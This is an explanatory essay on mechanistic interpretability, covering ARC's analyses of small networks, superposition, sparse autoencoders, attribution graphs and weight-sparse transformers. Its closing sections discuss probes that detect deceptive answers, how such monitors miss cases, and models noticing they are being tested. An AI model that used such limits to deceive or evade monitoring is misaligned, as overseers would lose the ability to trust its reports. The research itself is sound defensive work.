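ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the selection in training, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC has not measured this selection. The size of the weights gives an upper limit on it, but at 32 bits per weight that limit would be 320 bits, which is much too high to confirm the match.

### Thirty-two weights

The network with four hidden units takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights, and is right 98.5% of the time. It is the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

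Checking every region separately would no longer be good enough, because each check adds surprise and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The total surprise could exceed the number of bits in the weights. ARC used symmetries to reduce the number of checks. In the nine-number network, for example, swapping the two inputs never changes the output, so only half of the cases need checking. The symmetries in the 32-weight network are only approximate, and using them introduces some error.

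ARC produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. They are about as efficient as random sampling, a much weaker result than for the ten-weight network. ARC is also less certain that the explanation passes the surprise test. Still, the analysis was good enough for ARC to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

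### Where 432 weights resist

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers. It has 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can explain some of its units. Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others, and their weights are close to 0, 1 or −1. At each step, they change approximately as follows, where x is the number the network has just read:

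new unit 2 = max(unit 2 + unit 4, 0)

new unit 4 = max(x − unit 2 − unit 4, 0)

Together they keep track of the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Units 6 and 7 use these values:

new unit 6 = max(unit 2 − x, 0)

new unit 7 = max(unit 2 + unit 4 − x, 0)

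The table shows what happens with the numbers 0.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Unit 7 gives the maximum so far minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one when finding the maximum. After 0.8, unit 7 is 0.4 and unit 6 is 0, so leaving out 1.2 lowers the maximum to 0.8. Therefore, 1.2 is the largest number so far and 0.8 is the second largest. After 0.3, the two units are equal because leaving out 0.8 doesn't change the maximum.

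Unit 1 similarly leaves out the number two places before the latest. ARC extended this idea by building a network by hand that computes a maximum for each of the ten numbers it could leave out. It is right 99% of the time, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has only 16, so it can't be using exactly this design.

ARC has not been able to match most of the trained network's units to the hand-built ones. These 11 unmatched units have many more connections among themselves, and each may serve several purposes. Weights that are only close to 1 also cause errors, which matter more in units that depend on several others.

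Even a good description of the intended method would not be enough. The rule "it picks the second-largest number" gives an estimated accuracy of 100%, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. An estimate from about 20 random tests would typically be off by the same amount. To do much better, an explanation has to account for the network's mistakes, which may not follow any simple rule.

ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that matches random sampling at estimating this network's accuracy. To keep a method from succeeding by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the method's squared error over many of the resulting networks. Sampling is hard to match because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. Ten thousand runs take a laptop well under a second and typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points.

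### Attempts by readers

Readers of the online forum LessWrong took up the challenge in comments on ARC's post. One found that the activations of four units were close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared. The formula explained about 99% of the variation, though only about 95% in some cases. The reader had not yet fully worked out how the network's weights produce this pattern, or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

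Another reader, Martin Keane, replaced all but the two largest numbers with zeros, and the network then got every answer right. This suggests that the smaller numbers cause its mistakes. Removing almost any unit badly hurt accuracy, so an explanation could leave out very little. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. With the active units known, the rest of the calculation is linear, but each of the 90 pairs has its own formula.

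These descriptions predict the network's behaviour quite well, but neither reader had turned them into a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. As someone pointed out in a reply, that would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in test runs.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes an earlier challenge, in which Stephen Casper asked participants to recover the secret rule behind the labels he had used to train a small transformer. The winners did not find the rule, but they made a strong case that finding it from the network was not feasible, so Casper marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk.

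### Large random networks and small trained ones

ARC has since had more success with much larger, untrained networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC estimates the average outputs of such networks without running them. The networks have four hidden layers of 256 units, with about 328,000 random weights in total.

The method follows the distribution of the activations from layer to layer by tracking averages, variances and more complicated correlations. For example, if a unit's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average activation after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. For some levels of accuracy, the method needs less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needs, although ARC's code often takes longer to run because nobody has optimised it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods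 that compete with sampling on other random problems, such as estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula.

ARC can beat sampling on a random network with 328,000 weights but not on a trained one with 432. In a wide random network, the many small influences on a unit largely average out, and a few statistics describe the result. Training can create correlations that these statistics miss. The 432-weight network is also recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random layered ones, because recurrent networks reuse the same weights at every step.

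Researchers who want explanations for a practical purpose may see little point in this standard, since sampling measures the accuracy of such a small network almost instantly. ARC answers that sampling fails for rare events, such as a catastrophic action that never occurs in testing. On its random networks, ARC sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than a similar amount of sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but it doesn't follow that every useful explanation has to provide one.

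To extend the method to trained networks, ARC needs a way to find the structure that training creates and turn it into advice. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher writes that they do not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

The finished weights may also be the wrong thing to study. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no fast method can learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, studying its weights would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training. The argument is about the worst case, and nobody has shown that ordinary training hides structure like this. Nanda and colleagues followed a circuit as it formed, but only after finding it in the finished network, because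 their measurements depended on knowing its five frequencies.

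## How shared neurons hide the parts of a large model

Eleven of the 16 hidden units in ARC's 432-weight network may each serve several purposes. Neurons like these are common in large language models, so a list of what each neuron does would explain very little. The usual explanation for these shared neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mix of many neurons' activations, and each neuron takes part in many features.

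### Three features in two activations

Suppose a layer has only two activations and has to store three features, a, b and c. It can give each feature an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a is present, the activations are 1 and 0. When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their arrows. A later unit can measure a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adding the products. With only a present, this gives 1 for a and −0.5 for both b and c. The two wrong values are called *interference*. Since they are negative, ReLU replaces them with 0, and all three measurements are correct.

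Here is what happens with other combinations:

| Features present | Activations | Measured a, b, c after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| a | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| b | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| a and b | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| a, b and c | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at once, each comes out at half strength. Three active at once cancel completely, so later layers receive the same signal as they would from an input with no features.

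How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.03% of inputs. Giving a and b perpendicular arrows and leaving out c would lose c on 1% of inputs, about 34 times as many. But if each feature were present on half of all inputs, both arrangements would go wrong half the time, so sharing would gain nothing.

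In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that training can produce arrangements of this kind. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two activations and recover them with ReLU. When the features were usually all present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, and they warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

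*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes a larger toy model with 1,000 features. Nearly all the features' arrows had a length close to 1 or 0, and frequent features tended to have longer arrows. The features that such a network drops are therefore mostly rare.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer with n activations can hold only n perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The interference between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which was −0.5 for the three arrows above. A standard probability argument shows that at least e^(nε²/4) directions can fit into n dimensions with every cosine between −ε and ε. If ε is 0.2, every pair is within 12 degrees of a right angle, and the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions for 1,000 activations. It guarantees about 485 million for 2,000, because doubling the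 number of activations squares the guaranteed number of directions.

Features still have to be rare, because small amounts of interference add up. The cosine between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. If 100 other features are present, their effects on a measurement partly cancel, but typically still total about 0.3.

A network needs many more neurons to compute features than to store them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many new features at once, each present when two particular input features are both present. For example, a network might compute "fire" from "smoke" and "heat". Storing m features can take as few as about log m neurons if only a few features are present at a time, while computing them takes at least about √(m log m). For a million features,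 ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 neurons for storage and 4,500 for computation.

For networks that must never make a mistake, the proof only requires counting the bits that the weights need to record which pairs to combine. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 19 bits and specifying 1,000 pairs takes about 19,000. A network with fewer bits in its weights can't handle every possible choice of pairs. Adler and Shavit extend the argument to networks that make some errors.

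The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its number of neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features of this kind. For 10,000 neurons that is roughly 7.5 million, again ignoring constant factors. A list of what such a layer computes would be very long, but far shorter than the exponential number of directions might suggest. The bound applies to particular kinds of problem, including combining pairs and rearranging inputs, and a trained network may also compute other kinds of features.

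### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and only a few are present at once, it may be possible to work out the directions from a large collection of recorded activations. Researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to do this. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, give the usual form:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

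ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the list of activations at one place in the language model, and z is a much longer list of feature strengths. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights and biases, and σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. The result, ĥ, is an attempt to reconstruct h. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a *dictionary*. Training makes this total as small as possible:

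|h − ĥ|² + α × (penalty on z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and α sets how much this sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Researchers then label each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

The layer with three arrows shows why the size of the dictionary matters. A dictionary with the entries a, b and c can perfectly reconstruct any input with one feature. But if the autoencoder measures features as described above, it gives a and b a strength of 0.5 each when both are present, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. A dictionary of six entries can avoid this by adding an entry for each pair. With suitable thresholds, each single feature and each pair then activates exactly one entry and is reconstructed without error. The larger dictionary is better on both parts of the training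 objective, but it has no entry that is active whenever a is present, even though a is one of the three features the layer stores.

Something similar happens in language models, where researchers call it *feature splitting*. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) collected twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all twelve. Their features, which came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, also became less general as the dictionary grew. In a related problem, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, so that, for example, a feature for American cities does not respond to New York or Los Angeles.

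Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no dictionary size gives a basic set of units. Small dictionaries miss features that larger ones contain, while many entries in large dictionaries break down into combinations of simpler ones. Choosing a size therefore partly means choosing which concepts to use, much as the nine-number network can be described with a count or with "or" and "and".

Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. Anthropic's researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought they were quite likely still orders of magnitude short of the full number.

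### The error that remains

Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the reconstruction error has structure, rather than being random noise that gradually disappears as dictionaries improve. A linear function of the original activations predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly.

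We can predict where a dictionary will fail without knowing what it has missed. Engels and Smith suggest that the part of the error no linear function can predict may be different in kind from the rest. A better way of choosing feature strengths barely reduced that part, though using the outputs of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. According to the forum post *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, newer kinds of autoencoder have made no progress in explaining the error, which might be irreducible. But the failure of one family of methods doesn't show that every method will fail.

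### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature is usually a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own non-linear function. Following every connection between features would give circuits too large to study. They instead used *transcoders*, which predict a layer's output from its input using only a few features at a time. These features then replace the layer's neurons.

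In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that does this for a whole language model. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and groups of neurons that process each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all these groups of neurons with features that read activations at one layer and can contribute to every later one. They call the result a *replacement model*.

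The replacement model may not produce the output that someone wants to explain, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local version of it for each prompt. They add back the reconstruction error at every point and keep attention exactly as it was in the original run. These changes guarantee that the local version gives the same output as the original model, however bad the features are, so the match is no evidence for the explanation.

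An *attribution graph* shows how features affect one another in this local version. The strength of a connection between two features is the first feature's activation times the weight between them. For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 0.6. Each feature's total input is the sum of the contributions from the prompt's tokens, other features and the error terms. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes those with little effect on the output, and researchers group similar features by hand.

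*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

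To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because the change might have had no effect on the original model's output.

### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own judgement and without a fixed standard. They add that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so this does not mean they explained a quarter of the model's behaviour.

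Ameisen and colleagues report several more precise measures, for Haiku and for a smaller model with 18 layers:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model picks the same most probable next token | 18 layers | 50% of selected prompts |
| Normalised reconstruction error, with an average of 88 active features per token | 18 layers | 11.5% |
| Normalised reconstruction error, with an average of 235 active features per token | Haiku | 21.7% |

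The first measure is strict, because a mistake in one layer changes the input to all the later ones. The prompts were also harder than average, because they included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The *completeness* score measures the share of input to the important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so a path gets partial credit for the steps that avoid them. The *replacement* score counts only influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output through features. For one example graph, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. Replacement is lower because losses accumulate with each step. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 51% after three.

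*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* reports similar averages, 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, on two simple circuits about capital cities. These scores measure how much of a graph consists of named features, but not whether the names are right.

A graph also has to be small enough to read. In another example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

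Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the local version works the same way as the original by making the same changes to the activations in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the effects of a change a few layers later than for its final effects.

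### What the graphs leave out

Because the method keeps attention fixed, it shows what information moves from one token to another but not why. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally", and the graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the interesting part, which is how attention found that token. In simpler models, attention finds it because it comes straight after an earlier "Aunt". When a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model picked B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

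Graphs normally include only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and suppressed by features for well-known people. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers have to know to look for these suppressed features, which are missing from the graph.

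Error terms can also hide almost all of the computation behind a response. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software, with the request's spelling and capitals scrambled, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. The prompt was very different from the text used to train the dictionary. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a guarantee that covers unusual prompts.

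Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 to see exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had often mislabelled features when they relied on examples of text. For instance, they had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check labels this way for a topic such as honesty, because there is no complete list of cases.

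Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits.

### A small share of the activations

In July 2026, Anthropic published a different way of finding meaningful directions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for directions that affect what the model is likely to say. For each token in the vocabulary, the method calculates how a small change in the activations at a given layer would change that token's score, immediately or later in the text, and averages the result over a thousand prompts. Comparing the activations with the resulting directions gives a list of words.

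These words can reveal steps that never appear in the output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Midway through the sentence, the words included "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones.

Gurnee and colleagues call the sparse combinations of these directions the *J-space*. About 25 directions are typically active at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The rest lies outside the J-space.

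The J-space accounts for little of the variance in a model's activations but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues split the activations for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they swapped the J-space part of one concept for that of another, the new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the other parts instead, with the change scaled to the same size, this happened in only 5%.

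The J-space matters much more for some tasks than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed its most active directions, the model lost nearly all its ability to answer questions that require several unwritten reasoning steps. Its scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging the sentiment of a text hardly changed, and most of its predictions on ordinary text stayed the same. So no single percentage describes how much of the model the J-space explains. The figure is low when measured by variance and high when measured by reports of a chosen concept, and predictions on ordinary text depend mostly on activations outside the J-space. The method also covers only concepts that a single token can express, and its word lists are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers.

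### Faster circuits and divided weights

Testing connections by changing one activation at a time becomes too slow when a dictionary has many thousands of entries per layer. Yin and colleagues instead use a statistical method, CircuitLasso, that needs only recorded activations. It predicts each feature from a weighted sum of the features in an earlier layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the connections in the circuit.

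CircuitLasso made an average of 3.16 errors per circuit on 17 tasks from a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. The most accurate existing method in the comparison averaged 2.98 errors but took 49 seconds, compared with 16 for CircuitLasso. Most of CircuitLasso's errors were missing connections. These results measure how well the method recovers a known circuit, not what fraction of a large model's behaviour such circuits would explain.

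Yin and colleagues traced circuits between autoencoder features only in GPT-2 small, using sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one circuit, a feature for words ending in "-self" persisted through five layers. Another connection linked "hunger/thirst" to "-self", probably because such words often occur together in the training data. A regression can't distinguish such a connection from one the model uses, so someone still has to test it by changing the activations.

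The features can be useful without a full circuit. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, Yin and colleagues used the same kind of regression to find features related to gender and set them to zero. A program that predicted people's professions from the model's activations then improved from 70.8% to 81.5% accuracy on a balanced test. The result is good for one task but leaves almost all of what the model does unexplained.

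Other researchers divide up the weights instead of the activations. A weight of 5 might be the sum of 2 from a component that handles French and 3 from one that handles computer code. They look for components that are simple to describe, with only a few needed for any one input. The components have to add up to the original weights, so together they leave nothing out. But omitting those that seem irrelevant to a particular prompt can still cause errors.

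*Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses one such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. The method's developers built toy models with a narrow hidden layer to study it. Results on toy models do not measure how much of a large language model's behaviour such components could explain.

### With a perfect dictionary

Most of these gaps come from the tools, because superposition doesn't require anyone to keep attention patterns fixed or ignore inactive features. Someone who knew the three arrows in the first example could describe that layer exactly.

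Adler and Shavit show that much larger networks can also be understood despite superposition. They prove that computing features takes a minimum number of neurons, and they describe how to build a network that comes close to that minimum. The network sends each input feature along channels that belong to particular outputs, and many channels share the same neurons. It makes no errors as long as only a few input features are present. A person who knows this method and has the list of pairs can explain any output on those inputs. The list may be very long, but each entry is a separate fact that a person can look up. In later work, Adler and colleagues found the same channels in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

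An account that covers every input also has to include inputs where many features are present and interference is no longer small. The features' directions determine how much each pair interferes, so nobody has to examine all 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs in Haiku's dictionary of 30 million features. But later layers apply non-linear functions to the combined interference, and small errors there may cancel, disappear or change the answer. Even with a perfect dictionary, someone would still have to work out which of these happens. Developers can reduce the problem by training models to share neurons less, but this doesn't change the directions in a model that is already in use.

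## What can be learned without a complete interpretation

Developers can make a network easier to read by giving it very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron can affect only a few others, which leaves less room for one concept to spread over many neurons. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Researchers who work on ordinary networks usually aim for less, such as detecting one property in a model's activations or predicting its performance from the way it was trained.

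### Readable circuits and their price

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in a thousand. The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

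For each task, the researchers searched for a small set of nodes (neurons and other individual activations) that could do the task while all the others stayed frozen at their average values. The sparse model's circuits were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those of a *dense* model (one with ordinary nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it shows where the quoted text begins. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

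The circuit explains how the model does the task, but not everything the circuit's parts do. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. On the model's general training data, some nodes had a single meaning throughout, but others did not.

The team found an unexpected mistake in the model by studying a second circuit. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two closing brackets. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over all the tokens so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it does. Dense models of similar ability make the same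 mistake, which suggests that they also use an average, although their mistake could have another cause.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit and its supporting parts have 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could easily trace this circuit without starting from a known task.

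Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

To study an existing dense model, researchers trained a sparse one alongside it, with maps called bridges that translate each layer's activations from one model to the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, show that a concept in one model can correspond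 to something in the other, but the dense model may still use a different circuit.

### Small circuits can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But Drori also found that pruning, the search for small circuits, can produce circuits the model does not use.

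One of the tasks was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home" with the right pronoun. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task had about 10 nodes. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so pruning must have created the behaviour by removing particular nodes.

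Another test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get them all right by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. The second method always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have depended on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on these prompts.

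A reader's comment on Drori's post suggests that this happens because many important nodes can be removed from a large network if their effects cancel in just the right way to give the desired answer. The reader recommends removing various subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, chosen either at random or to make the circuit fail, because a faithful circuit should still work whichever subset is removed.

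Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. He also set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks averages may give more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task then needs about 100 nodes. The circuit for quotation marks has further support. The OpenAI team found that removing its nodes from the full model ruined performance, and they checked their descriptions by swapping activations. Still, a small circuit that gives the right answers is poor evidence on its own, especially if someone found it by searching for those two properties.

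### Descriptions written by machines

A day per circuit is far too slow for a large model, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for single weights. Their program removes a weight, finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and shows those places to another language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters.

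To test a function f, the program removes the weight everywhere except where f says it matters, and measures how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery(f) = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Here L₀ is the intact model's loss, L₁ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored where f applies. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it where f applies lowers the loss to 2.3401. The recovery is then 1 − 0.0001/0.0004, or 75%, just enough to pass. Restoring the weight everywhere else must recover no more than 25%, and f may apply to at most half of the text. Without that last rule, an f that applied to all text would pass.

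One weight in the OpenAI model mattered only at the words "import" and "from", which Python programs use to load other code. The function for this weight had a recovery of 100%, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered nothing. The results for most weights were less clear-cut. The table excludes weights that are exactly zero.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
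|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, since Drori's two models have the same architecture. But even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Some of these failures may come from the method. The most common kind of function uses a single token, and even the longer ones rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. These functions can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Stronger language models also wrote better functions, and changing which model wrote them shifted the percentages by as much as 30 points.

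The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it then does, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out. We can know that a weight matters at "import" without knowing which next tokens it makes more likely.

A sparse transformer of this kind has tens of thousands of nonzero weights. A list describing 50,000 weights in one line each would fill 1,000 pages at 50 lines a page. A person could look up any weight in the list, but could hardly work out how all the weights act together. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be so large that people may need AI systems to understand them.

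An account that only a machine can follow is not a complete interpretation in the strict sense, which requires that people can follow it, but it could still support a guarantee. A person can rely on a proof with a billion steps if they understand the property it establishes and trust the short program that checks it. Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits are a small example, since a computer worked through the cases and people only have to read the result. ARC's mechanistic estimates could also be useful even if no person understands them, because an algorithm may be able to use them.

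Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, objects that using a larger system to explain a smaller one only moves the problem, because the larger system then needs explaining. The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar worry about systems that put a model's activations into words, since they can invent thoughts that the model never had. Cheng's objection would hold if we had to trust the larger system's explanation, but we can run a Python function written by Gemini and see whether it works without understanding Gemini. However, the test covers only samples of ordinary text, so a function could pass and still miss a rare prompt on which the weight matters.

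### Detecting one property

For many purposes, it would be enough to know whether a model's activations contain one property, such as an intention to deceive. A probe, the small program described earlier, reads such a property from activations without requiring an explanation of the rest of the network.

A probe can succeed by reading information that the network never uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, therefore say that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information, and changing the activations can give the network false information about the property.

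In the nine-number network, the unit h₂ meets all three conditions for the property "both inputs are 1", as long as the inputs are zeros and ones. It is active only when the property holds. If we set it to 0 on the input (1, 1), the output changes from 0 to 2, so the network uses it. If we set it to 1 on the input (1, 0), the output falls from 1 to −1, which counts as 0, the answer for (1, 1). Suppose we add a third hidden unit that copies x₁ but has an output weight of 0. A probe could read x₁ from it perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output.

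Partial tools have had mixed results. When Yin and colleagues removed gender-related features from Gemma-2-9B, a program that predicts professions became more accurate. But *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages. It also describes a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to carry out one task but did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

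Simple tools can also be better than complicated ones at changing what a model does. In *activation steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a property. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

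Whether a detector is good enough depends on how common the property it detects is. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe flags 95 of these and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is right. It would still be useful to someone who can check 10,000 answers but not a million. But it misses five deceptive answers, and its error rates may be different for a kind of deception missing from its training examples.

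### Explaining the training

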